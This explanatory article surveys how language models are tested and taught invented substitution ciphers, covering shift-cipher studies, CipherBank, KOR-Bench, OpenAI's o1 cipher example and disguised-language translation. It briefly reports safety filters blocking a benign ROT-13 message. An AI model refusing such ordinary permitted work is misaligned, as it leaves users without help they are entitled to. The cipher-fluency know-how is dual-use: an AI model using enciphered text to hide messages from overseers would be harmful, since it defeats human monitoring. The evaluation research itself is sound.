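# Teaching language models invented ciphers by prompting and by fine-tuning

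## What an invented cipher is and what counts as knowing one

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of a message with another letter, always the same one, so anyone with the replacement table can decode the message. The table is the key, the ordinary message is the plaintext, and the encoded message is the ciphertext. Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on ciphers with newly invented keys because such keys almost certainly don't appear in the models' training text. If a model can use one of these ciphers, it must have learned to during the experiment or worked it out on the spot. The results matter to AI safety because evaluators often judge whether a model can do something just by asking it to.

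One familiar key follows the order of the letters on a keyboard, so a becomes q, b becomes w, c becomes e, and so on. Under this key, "copper ore" becomes "eghhtk gkt". The spaces stay in place, and the double p becomes a double h. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) represents a key as a permutation π of the alphabet. Encoding turns each plaintext letter m into π(m), and decoding applies the inverse, π⁻¹, to each ciphertext letter.

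### Why the key should be random

The keyboard-order key is a poor test because both the key and the keyboard layout have appeared in print, the layout countless times, so a model that decodes it may be recalling something it saw in training. ROT-13, the common cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, has the same problem. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, concluded that the models they tested, mostly from 2024, could decode only methods that occur in training text and could not handle arbitrary letter substitutions. Their data don't support the second claim, because none of their nine encryption methods was a substitution cipher with a random key.

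A random key removes the doubt about whether a model is recalling the cipher from its training data. There are 26 choices for the letter that stands for a, 25 for b, 24 for c, and so on, giving 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible keys. If the web held a billion different keys, the probability that a random draw would match one of them would be roughly 2.5 in 10^18. Experimenters can also restrict the draw and still have enough keys. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages, including German, Turkish and Hindi, by permuting vowels only among vowels and consonants only among consonants, so that the words still looked plausible. The same restriction in English would leave about 6 × 10^21 keys, far more than any model's training data could have contained.

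We can also use the number of keys to measure how much there is to learn. If all keys are equally likely, a key holds log2(26!) bits of information, or about 88.4, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. That is about 11 bytes, the size of eleven characters of plain text. Seeing "copper ore" next to "eghhtk gkt" reveals five letters of the key (c, o, p, e and r), worth about 23 bits, and leaves about 5 × 10^19 possible keys. The whole key is tiny compared with what a language model retains from training, so if an invented cipher is hard for a model, the difficulty probably lies in using the key rather than in storing it.

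### How much ciphertext gives the key away

Codebreaking means recovering the plaintext without the key. It is possible because English is repetitive and most strings of letters are not English. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs in principle before only one solution remains. He called this length the unicity distance and estimated it as H(K)/D, where H(K) is the information in the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. Twenty-six equally likely letters could carry 4.7 bits each, but English letters carry about 1.5, so the redundancy of English is about 3.2 bits per letter. Dividing the key's 88.4 bits by 3.2 gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters.

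The figure of 28 letters is rough. Shannon's summary used a lower redundancy, 0.7 decimal digits or about 2.3 bits a letter, and put the base-10 logarithm of 26! at about 20. The preface to his 1945 memorandum, hosted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, gives the correct value as about 27. Dividing the corrected value by 0.7 gives 38 letters. Shannon's fuller calculation still gives about 27 letters, because it accounts for short messages not using the whole key. If a message has no z, nobody has to work out what stands for z. He also reported that real cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while for those of 20 letters it was usually easy to find several.

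In practice codebreaking takes more text than this. Shannon's figure describes a codebreaker with unlimited time, who can weigh every key against exact knowledge of how probable each English message is. A real solver begins with cruder evidence, such as the fact that e is the commonest letter, and in 28 letters of English one expects only three or four e's, too few for the count to be dependable. People who solve these puzzles by hand typically want about 50 letters. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a small specialised network to do nothing but break substitution ciphers, and it often made five or more errors on texts under 30 characters. By about 75 characters it made at most one error in over 90% of texts. (They counted spaces and punctuation, so the number of letters was somewhat smaller.)

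Shen and Smith also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a cryptogram whose solution was "simplicity saves strength". In one attempt the model answered "understand your limits", which has the wrong number of letters, and in another it gave up after almost eight minutes. The wrong answer was a mistake, since anyone can check it against the ciphertext. Giving up is less clearly a failure, because the message has only 23 letters, below the 28-letter estimate, and "safes" fits the letter pattern of the middle word as well as "saves" does. Shen and Smith's own network also got that word wrong.

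### Four abilities behind one score

"Knowing" a cipher can mean at least four things, and tests often fold several of them into one number:

- Applying a given key: the prompt contains the table, and the model encodes or decodes a text with it.
- Codebreaking: the prompt contains ciphertext but no key.
- Answering questions in ciphertext: an encoded question arrives, and the model returns the right answer, perhaps as one encoded word.
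- Writing long correct ciphertext: the model composes several sentences and gets the letters right throughout.

Applying a key is easy to distinguish from codebreaking in theory, but it is harder to do so from a model's score. Shannon noted that the legitimate reader differs from the codebreaker only in knowing which key is in use. But a model that has seen examples covering every letter except o can still read "c_pper _re", because it knows English. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* therefore compares its trained network with two simple decoders. One looks up the letter pairs that have appeared in the prompt and leaves a blank for the rest. The other fills the blanks with the most common English letters not yet used. A model that does better than plain lookup on unseen letters is guessing from its knowledge of the language, which is useful but different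 from having learned the key.

A model asked a question in ciphertext may write out the decoded question, answer it in ordinary English and then encode the answer. This shows that it can apply a key and answer questions, which could be tested separately. To count as fluent, a model must read ciphertext and answer in it without first writing out the plaintext. A multiple-choice test in ciphertext is weak evidence of fluency, because recognising a couple of words may be enough to pick the right option, and guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

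Long answers are harder to get entirely right because errors accumulate. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 500-letter reply will be free of errors less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per letter, that rises to about 61%. So a model could score well on one-word answers and still rarely write a paragraph without errors.

There is evidence that reading and writing are separate abilities. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 dictionary entries, sample translations and grammar notes for their disguised languages, and had a second model list the errors in each translation. These aids improved translation into English but did little for translation from English. Both were still poor, with only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of those into the disguised language scoring above the lowest possible mark. The task was also harder than using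 an English cipher with the key supplied, because the model had only a partial dictionary for what looked like an unknown language.

### Why scrambled letters are awkward for a language model

A person decoding "eghhtk" sees six letters, but a language model receives numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. In the most common methods for building a vocabulary, described in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026), a program repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that frequently occur together in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that a token need not match a word, a prefix or any other unit of language.

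Ciphertext contains few of the sequences that were frequent in the sample. "Copper" may well be a single token, while "eghhtk" might be split into "eg", "hh" and "tk", depending on the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues replaced more and more of the characters in an English essay at random, and the average number of characters per token fell exponentially. A common rule of thumb puts that average at four for ordinary text. They added noise rather than applying a fixed cipher, so ciphertext may not follow their curve exactly, but there is little reason to expect the direction to differ.

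The fragments make the text longer and hide its letters. The key maps p to h, but the model receives a number that stands for "hh" and can use the rule only if it has already learned how that chunk is spelled. Maskey and colleagues cite this mismatch between letters and tokens as one reason models struggle with ciphers.

The splitting itself may not cause most of the trouble. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary text cut into unusually small pieces and found that they could work with it, though performance generally declined as the pieces got smaller. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation: models given single characters can put the familiar words back together internally. But the letters in both studies still spelled English words. A model that has read "copper"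 thousands of times can rebuild it from c-o-p-p-e-r, but it has no familiar word to rebuild from e-g-h-h-t-k. Experimenters can avoid the spelling problem by swapping whole tokens instead, as in *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), where every "school" might become "apple". This still tests whether a model can learn a fixed, reversible code, but not whether it can handle letters.

Tokens also allow a shortcut. Under the keyboard-order key, "the" always becomes "zit", so a model could memorise the enciphered forms of common words without working out which letter replaces which. It would then read simple sentences well but make mistakes on rare surnames.

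### Asking, showing and training

Zero-shot testing means giving a model a task with no worked examples in the prompt. For an invented cipher, the prompt must still contain either the key or enough ciphertext to break it. Otherwise no one could find the right answer, and the model's failure would not be evidence about the model. A zero-shot test measures whether the model can apply a given key if the prompt includes one, and whether it can break the cipher if the prompt doesn't.

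Few-shot testing adds worked examples to the prompt. The few-shot prompt of Maskey and colleagues held nine pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, one for each encryption method. One pair may be enough for a model to recognise a cipher it has seen before. With an invented cipher, the model has to work out the key from the examples, so it matters which letters they contain. "Copper ore" has only five different letters, while "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has all 26. Researchers call learning from examples in the prompt in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so what the model learns doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the examples.

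Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. The experimenter assembles many examples, such as encoded questions with their encoded answers. For each example, the training program measures how probable the model made the desired answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. Afterwards, the prompt doesn't need to include the key or any examples. But the weight changes aren't restricted to storing the 88 bits of the key, so they may also make the model better at matching the form of the answers or at spelling.

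Suppose a model has the key in its prompt but cannot answer encoded questions until it is fine-tuned. It may have lacked the ability until training built it. Shen and Smith's network, for example, started untrained, and after practice on 1,500 different keys it could break new ones, which it could not do reliably after 1,000. But a large language model has already learned English and probably the answers to the questions. It may have lacked only some practice with one small table, in which case the ability was largely there and the first test failed to bring it out. Either explanation would produce a low score before training and a high one after it, so the two scores alone cannot show which is right.

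## Measuring what the model can do before it is taught

A low baseline score, measured before training, is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would have scored higher on the same test. If the test cuts answers off halfway, or a safety filter blocks the questions, any model will do badly, and a higher score after training may only mean that the obstacle is gone.

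The most careful work on this uses shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 25 of them, including ROT-13, so they represent invented ciphers poorly. But the same procedure decodes them all, and some appear on the web far more often than others, so researchers can vary how familiar a cipher is to the model without changing the task.

### The shift-cipher experiments

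In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode 100 sentences from a news site under each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and showed one sentence with its encoding, so the models had the whole key. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at a shift of 13 and zero at all the others.

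The most common letter shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, were 1, 3 and 13. Tutorials use 1 and 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A person who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2, but at unfamiliar shifts GPT-4 often produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the ciphertext. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

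*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) showed that GPT-4 could do more than recall three memorised ciphers. The test used single seven-letter words, each made of exactly two tokens, in five groups ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt told it to decode one letter per line before answering, its average rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

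They then separated three influences on the score:

- Probability of the answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the words in the most probable group and 26% of those in the least probable.
- Memorisation. Accuracy jumped at 13, the commonest shift, although 13 is also the furthest one can have to move a letter.
- Noisy step-by-step work. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, because a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward.

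We would expect the last pattern if moving a letter one place carried a small risk of error. A shift of n needs min(n, 26 − n) moves per letter. If each move went wrong 1% of the time, a seven-letter word would come out right about 93% of the time with a shift of 1 (7 moves) and about 43% of the time with a shift of 12 (84 moves). Prabhakar and colleagues didn't fit this exact formula, but in their statistical analysis they found significant effects for the minimum number of moves, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer.

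Their breakdown of the answers shows that scoring only the final line can misrepresent how well a model decodes. For the most common words at a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote out a fully correct set of letters for only 16 words in 100 but gave 70 correct answers. It was correcting its decoding errors by choosing a likely word. For nonsense words at a shift of 4, these corrections made the results worse, and GPT-4 wrote out 21 correct sets of letters but gave only 8 correct answers overall.

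A model trained to reason at length before answering did much better, but it had the same weakness. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were probable, but worse at 12 when they were not. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the shift of 12, which is rarer, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

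### What newer measurements cover

These results are now out of date, and the benchmarks that followed don't quite replace them. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encoded 262 short texts, such as invented police records and bank details, in nine ways, making 2,358 problems. Each prompt contained three decoded examples, and an answer counted only if every character was right. They rejected a test without examples because the model would try every cipher it knew until the text made sense.

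Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 45%, but that average obscures the results most relevant to invented ciphers. None of the nine methods uses a random key. The closest is ParityShift, a substitution cipher designed by Li and colleagues that swaps neighbouring letters (b with c, d with e, and so on, ending with z and a). It is less likely than ROT-13 to have appeared in the models' training data.

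| Model | ROT-13 | ParityShift | All nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 58% | 45% |
| o1 | 60% | 12% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 1% | 9% |

Every model in the table did worse on the unfamiliar substitution, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's 58% suggests that at least some models of that generation could decode ciphers that were not in their training text. It doesn't show that Claude could decode a cipher with a random key, because ParityShift follows a rule that a model can infer from a few letters.

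CipherBank's published scores stop with models from around the end of 2024, so 45% doesn't show what a model can do in late 2026. More recent work measures related skills. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five current models the source code of real encryption schemes and asked for programs that attack them. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. This is far harder than decoding a substitution cipher, but it is a different task, and a model that can write a working attack might still make mistakes when it decodes a paragraph letter by letter.

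At the other extreme, Bafna and colleagues tested whether a model could undo their disguise without being told the key or the underlying language. It consistently mistook disguised Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. The model failed at codebreaking, but the test was harsh, since Shannon's solver knows which language to expect. None of these results measures how well a current model decodes English with a random key in its prompt, so an experimenter who wants to teach an invented cipher has to measure that first.

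The measurement also depends heavily on the set-up. Maskey and colleagues recorded 3% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a shift of 3, and 4% with examples in the prompt. In CipherBank, the same model reached 55% on ROT-13. The shift, the texts and the prompts all differed, and CipherBank's three examples all used the cipher in question, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The first result alone would have been good reason to think the model incapable.

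### When a failure is the test's fault

It makes sense to run the baseline twice, once with unlimited written reasoning and once without any, and to report both, because the two runs measure different abilities. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. Those zeros understated its ability to apply the key, because it could do some of the work once it had room to write. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell back to about the level of answering at once, so the improvement depended on writing the actual letters. The zeros were the right result for a test of fluency, which rules out writing the plaintext first.

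An "instant" setting doesn't guarantee the second condition. In the blog post *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent one ROT-13 message to several chatbots and concluded that even the fast, non-reasoning ones could read it. But DeepSeek's fast model spent 21 seconds decoding the message one letter at a time in its visible reasoning. This is good evidence that the model could apply ROT-13, but it isn't evidence that the model could read ROT-13 fluently.

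Maskey and colleagues limited each output to 1,536 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning on their longer texts. Those texts ran to about 300 characters. If a model uses four tokens for each letter, as it might in writing "P -> C", a text with 250 letters takes 1,000 tokens before the model has written its answer or checked anything. The Bacon cipher leaves even less room because it turns each letter into a group of five. Its ciphertexts averaged 760 tokens, so copying one out would use about half the limit. No model got more than 1% of the Bacon texts right. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the cipher's rarity and the number of tokens it produces. They may well be right, but the models may also have reached the output limit before they could finish.

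Short output limits are worst for unfamiliar ciphers, where models need to write the most. An experimenter should count how many answers the limit cut off and rerun those with a higher limit. Better models still have this problem. When the models in CryptanalysisBench failed to break a scheme that has a known attack, they had typically found the right idea but used up their budget turning it into working code.

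Awkward tokens are a plausible cause of low scores, and researchers can test for this. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it got 99.9% right, so it could identify the letters in its tokens, at least for real words. In the benchmark of Maskey and colleagues, text in a shift of 3 took 2.48 times as many tokens as the plaintext, and text in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, took 2.44 times as many. Yet GPT-4o decoded 66% of the first and 12% of the second. The number of tokens can't explain that gap, which is probably due to the model's familiarity with each cipher. With an invented cipher, the simplest check is to rerun the baseline with a space between adjacent letters, which usually gives each letter its own token (word breaks then need a separate mark). If the score rises sharply, the key wasn't the main difficulty.

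A refusal can also look like inability. In Sweigart's test, a safety filter paused the chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and when he switched to the older Sonnet 4, he got a notice that Claude could not respond. A script that only marks answers right or wrong would have given both models zero, though other chatbots read the cipher without trouble. Anthropic's help page warns that encoded data can set off the filters and advises users to explain why they are including it. Experimenters can follow that advice, and should record refusals separately from right and wrong answers. If a model refuses 30 messages out of 100 and decodes 60 of the other 70, its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 86% if they are excluded.

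A model can also appear to lack an ability because the prompt withholds information it needs. When Li and colleagues told the models which encryption method they had used, DeepSeek-R1 gained almost 32 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5. Much of R1's difficulty had been identifying the cipher. A baseline test of whether a model can apply the key to an invented cipher should therefore include the entire table in the prompt.

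### When a success proves little

A few lines of code can decode any substitution cipher given the key, so a model that can run code will get a near-perfect score without decoding the text itself. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* reports that running code beat reasoning in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points across 40 algorithmic tasks. Changing the form of the written reasoning without running anything made almost no difference (0.15 points), so the advantage seems to come from executing the code. Many chat products have code tools switched on by default. An experimenter should turn them off in the settings, since a model may use them even when told not to, and should check the logs for tool calls.

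A high score could also come from memory if the test uses a key that has appeared in print. Sweigart's message was in ROT-13, and Maskey and colleagues used a shift of 3 and, for two harder ciphers, the key "SECRETKEY". Using a new random key for every run prevents this.

The remaining possibility is that a model guesses the likely word instead of decoding it. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences, changed one word in each to something odd but grammatical, and encoded them in ROT-13. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Both models wrote the expected word more often than the one in the encoded sentence. On the original sentence, guessing the expected word would have received full marks.

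Li and colleagues found models replacing words with synonyms, which is even clearer evidence of guessing, because letter-by-letter decoding could not turn a word into its synonym. When they added noise to their 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%. Noise may also make a text harder in other ways, so guessing may not account for the whole drop. Still, a baseline that uses only sensible sentences will overstate how well the model can decode.

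The test should include plaintexts that a model can't guess from knowing English, such as sentences with one wrong word, made-up surnames, and shuffled words. It should also include ordinary sentences, since people will mostly want to use the cipher for those. The gap between scores on the two kinds of text shows how much of the score on ordinary sentences comes from guessing.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

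With independent errors, a model that gets each letter right with probability p decodes n letters without a mistake with probability pⁿ. For a message of 100 letters:

| Accuracy per letter | Messages without an error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model that gets 95 letters in 100 right clearly knows most of the key, but it will score close to zero if only perfect messages count. If fine-tuning then raised its accuracy per letter from 95% to 99.9%, its score on whole messages of about 100 letters would rise from under 1% to 90%. Training would appear to have created a new ability, when it had only made the model more accurate at something it could already mostly do.

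Real errors aren't independent, and the change in a score with text length can show this. In CipherBank, o1 solved 47.6% of the shorter texts, which averaged 70 characters, and 34.4% of the longer ones, which averaged 182. If o1 failed only through independent errors on single characters, at the same rate in every text, 47.6% on the short texts would imply about 15% on the long ones. The actual decline was much smaller, probably because o1 could handle some of the nine ciphers at almost any length and others hardly at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by less than one percentage point between the shorter and longer texts.

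Scoring by letter also needs care, because one missing letter shifts every letter after it. If a model decodes "copper ore" as "coper ore", a comparison position by position finds only the first three characters right. Researchers therefore count edits, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Here, one edit in ten characters gives a similarity of 0.9. Even random guesses scored about 0.19 in the tests by Maskey and colleagues. On Atbash, GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.51 but got only 12% of texts exactly right. The first figure suggests partial knowledge of the cipher, though some of that similarity may come from good guesses.

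Tallying the errors by letter also helps. If a model reads every h as k and makes no other mistakes, it has one entry of the cipher table wrong. If its errors fall on all letters about equally, it has the table but applies it inconsistently. Both models could have the same overall accuracy, but they would need different teaching.

When testing a model with questions in ciphertext, the experimenter should report separate scores for letters, whole messages and answers. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and its reply decodes to "Camberra", the message contains an error but the answer is right. If the reply decodes to "Sydney", the model may have used the cipher perfectly and got the capital wrong. The experimenter should also ask the same questions in plain English, so that facts the model doesn't know in English either aren't counted as cipher errors.

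A score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't do the task if it attempted only a few messages. A model that succeeds 14% of the time will fail 20 messages in a row about once in 20 experiments. With 100 messages, the number McCoy and colleagues used for each shift, a model's success rate would have to be as low as about 3% for it to score zero that often. Spreading the messages over several random keys is better still, because one key may happen to produce text that splits into easier tokens than another.

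## Teaching the cipher in the prompt

The easiest way to teach a model an invented cipher is through the prompt, which can include the key, a few solved examples, or a dictionary of enciphered words with notes on grammar. Each leaves the model a different amount to work out, so a report that a model "couldn't learn the cipher from the prompt" means little unless we know what the prompt contained.

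A model that has the key only has to apply it. It must split each word into letters, look up each letter in the table and write down its counterpart without losing its place. The layout of the table may matter a little. A table sorted by plaintext letter suits encoding, but to decode a letter the model has to search the unsorted column. Adding a second table sorted by ciphertext letter removes that search.

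Solved examples require more work from the model, which has to notice that the cipher works letter by letter, line up the two texts, build the table itself and then apply it. The examples may also not include every letter. At ordinary English letter frequencies, three examples of 100 letters each would miss about three letters of the alphabet on average, most likely from among j, q, x and z. Three missing letters can pair with the three unused ciphertext letters in six ways, and the examples give no evidence for choosing among them. If only one letter is missing, the model can find its ciphertext letter by elimination.

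How much a dictionary reveals depends on the plaintext language. If it is English, each entry works like a short solved example. Bafna and colleagues, however, disguised other languages and listed the meanings in English. In their disguised Spanish, "hermano" became "golñífó", which the dictionary defined as "brother". "Golñífó" and "brother" both have seven letters, but matching them letter by letter would produce a false key in which o and ó both stand for r. A model with this kind of dictionary has to translate, choosing the right sense of each word, inflecting it and putting the words in order.

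An experimenter can test a model on the same messages, first with the key and then with only examples, to see whether it struggles more to work out the key or to apply it. If the model scores 90% with the key and 30% with the examples, its main difficulty is working out the key. If it scores 30% both times, its main difficulty is probably applying the key.

### When the prompt contains the rule

In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models full written rules for unfamiliar ciphers. They took 25 uncommon methods from puzzle websites, altered substitution tables and some of the steps so that the rules would not match common training text, and wrote ten questions for each. The benchmark also has 25 invented mathematical operators with ten questions each. These are a useful comparison because they also require a model to follow a rule it has only just read.

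| Model | Invented operators | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 86% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 88% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 7% |

All five models could follow new rules about mathematics, but only the two that OpenAI had trained to reason at length did nearly as well with ciphers. The cipher rules were much longer, averaging about 2,400 characters against 51 for the mathematical rules, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. GPT-4o scored 92% on questions about fictional worlds whose descriptions averaged about 4,600 characters, although those questions were multiple-choice and so easier to guess.

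Some of the 25 ciphers rearrange letters instead of replacing them, so 83% isn't an estimate of how well o1-preview could apply a random alphabet. The scores are also two years old, but they show that a 2024 model could follow most unfamiliar cipher rules from a description, without examples or fine-tuning.

### Finding the rule from one example

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, includes a cipher that o1-preview solved without being given the rule. The prompt contained one example, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx", with its meaning, "Think step by step". The model had to use this example to decode "oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz".

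Each plaintext letter becomes two letters whose positions in the alphabet average to the position of the original. O is the 15th letter and y is the 25th, so "oy" averages to 20, which is t. F (6) and j (10) average to 8, which is h. The decoded message is "There are three r's in strawberry".

The same letter can be written as several different pairs, so this isn't a substitution cipher. In the message, t appears as "oy", "su" and "nz". A model therefore can't decode the message by memorising the pairs in the example. Only 8 of the message's 27 pairs also occur in the example, and looking those up gives "t?e?? ??? ???ee ?? ?? st???b???y". The letter r occurs seven times in the message but isn't in "Think step by step". The model had to work out the arithmetic to decode the other 19 pairs.

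OpenAI published o1-preview's written reasoning on the problem. It starts by miscounting "Think step by step" as 18 letters, which is correct only if the spaces count. The model then tried matching letters one to one and taking every other letter, and considered an anagram. It made progress when it listed the word lengths, which were 10, 8, 4 and 8 letters in the ciphertext and 5, 4, 2 and 4 in the plaintext. Since every word had doubled in length, the model split the ciphertext into pairs and looked for a way to turn "oy" into "t".

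Adding the alphabet positions of o and y gave 40 and subtracting them gave 10, but t is 20. Wrapping 40 around the alphabet gave 14, which is n. The model then noticed that o comes five places before t and y five places after it, so it tried the average. It checked this rule against all 15 pairs in the example. A rule that produced letters at random would match all 15 about once in 10^21 attempts, so the check left little room for doubt.

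The model still made errors. It counted 22 letters in the last word of the message and couldn't get the pairs to come out evenly. After several failed attempts, it numbered the letters one at a time, found that there were 20, and decoded the word as "strawberry".

A model that has to answer immediately must settle on a rule before it writes the first letter, so it can't try one and reject it. By writing out its reasoning, o1-preview could test a guess, drop it if the numbers didn't fit, and reuse its earlier results. Writing also helped with tokenization, because the average of o and y is easy to compute from their positions in the alphabet, "15" and "25", but much harder to compute from ciphertext tokens that may not line up with the letter pairs.

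Writing out steps wasn't enough on its own. In OpenAI's side-by-side comparison, GPT-4o also set out a step-by-step process, but it only split the message at its spaces and asked for more decoding rules. OpenAI says o1's training taught it to recognise mistakes and to change approach when one isn't working. The published reasoning fits that account, since o1-preview abandoned several ideas before finding the right one.

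### How far one success can be trusted

The example shows that o1-preview found an unfamiliar cipher rule at least once, but not how often it would succeed. OpenAI chose the problem as a showcase, and a model that solved such puzzles one time in ten could have produced a solution that looked just as impressive. Outsiders can no longer check the success rate by running the prompt through OpenAI's API, because the company has withdrawn o1-preview from it.

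Li and colleagues' CipherBank benchmark uses nine ciphers, one of which, DualAvgCode, was inspired by OpenAI's example. Given the benchmark's usual three solved examples, the full version of o1 decoded 50% of the DualAvgCode texts perfectly and DeepSeek-R1 decoded 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark overall, decoded 5%, and GPT-4o decoded almost none.

So o1 could find such a rule, but models that write out their reasoning couldn't do so in general. The other three reasoning models in the test, including o1-mini, all scored below 3%. Naming the encryption method in the prompt raised o1-mini's overall benchmark score by about 14 points, which suggests that finding the rule was part of its difficulty.

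Even 50% may understate how often o1 found the rule. CipherBank's texts average 134 characters, compared with 27 letters in OpenAI's message, so a model that knew the rule could still get many of them wrong through small mistakes.

### An enciphered language and a dictionary

Bafna and colleagues wanted to study how models learn languages with little written material. Enciphered languages suit this because researchers can decode a model's output and score it with tools made for the original language. They gave each of the ten enciphered languages an invented name. Spanish became Serra, which they introduced in the prompt as a newly discovered Romance language, without mentioning a cipher.

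GPT-5.1 translated 100 passages per language in each direction, first with no help and then with more and more material:

1. Word meanings, including near matches when the dictionary lacked the exact word.
2. Three sample translations, chosen for their similarity to the passage.
3. Dictionary entries for base forms, so that the model could look up "come" when it met "came".
4. Grammatical labels for each word, such as part of speech, tense and number.
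5. A short description of the language's syntax, including its usual word order.

With no help, the model wrote fluent English that had nothing to do with the input. It translated a disguised Marathi remark about not needing a library as "The wise river carries stories to the distant mountains." With more material in the prompt, its translations into English got closer to the meaning. Entries for base forms helped it find more of the words, and grammatical labels sometimes helped it choose between two senses of a word.

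The apparent size of the improvement depends on how the translations are scored. One score gives each translation a penalty of 5 points for each minor error, 10 for each major error and 25 for each critical error, up to a limit of 25. Over the whole sequence of materials, this penalty fell by at most 3 points in any language, which is less than the penalty for one minor error. Of the translations into English, 88.1% received the full 25-point penalty.

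Another measure, chrF, compares the letter sequences in a translation with those in a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 26 with no help, 42 with all the material and 61 when GPT-5.1 translated the unenciphered languages. The material closed almost half the gap between the lowest and highest of these scores.

Both scores have weaknesses. The penalty scheme hides partial understanding because it gives a translation with one critical error the same mark as complete nonsense, while chrF gives 26 points to English unrelated to the input. Bafna and colleagues also read samples of the output and found that GPT-5.1 understood more but that its translations were still unusable, which seems the fairest reading of the scores.

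Writing hardly improved, and 99% of the translations from English got the lowest mark. GPT-5.1 with all five kinds of material did only slightly better on the two scores that measure meaning than a program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent.

A reader who knows most of the words can often guess how they fit together, especially when translating into English, but a writer has to get the endings, word order and idioms right. When GPT-5.1 translated "in other words" into disguised French, its output decoded to "dedans autre mots" ("inside other words"), where a French speaker would write "autrement dit". The syntax notes helped the model reorder short phrases, but in longer sentences it soon stopped following them.

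GPT-5.1 writes ordinary French well, but the materials gave it no easy way to connect the disguised language with French. The 1% result is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can write in a cipher when it has the key.

The prompts also asked for only the translation, and Bafna and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning to future work. We don't know how much better GPT-5.1 would have done if it had been able to compare word endings or check its word order before answering.

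Some failures came from the materials. The dictionary search for the German word for "parasocial" returned a near match, and the model wrote "paranoid relationships". When Bafna and colleagues replaced the dictionary with word-by-word output from Google Translate, which covers nearly every form of every word, translation into English improved. German gained more than 10 points on one of the meaning scores. One translation from disguised Turkish changed from "To me, fortune, proclaim it!" to "Wish me luck!", although they picked that example to illustrate the effect.

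Writing in the disguised language improved more when the English was first translated into a language related to the target, such as Marathi for disguised Hindi, and GPT-5.1 received that version with a matching dictionary and examples. Human judges preferred the resulting word order, because related languages tend to have similar word order. Overall scores rose only slightly, and most of the output was still unusable.

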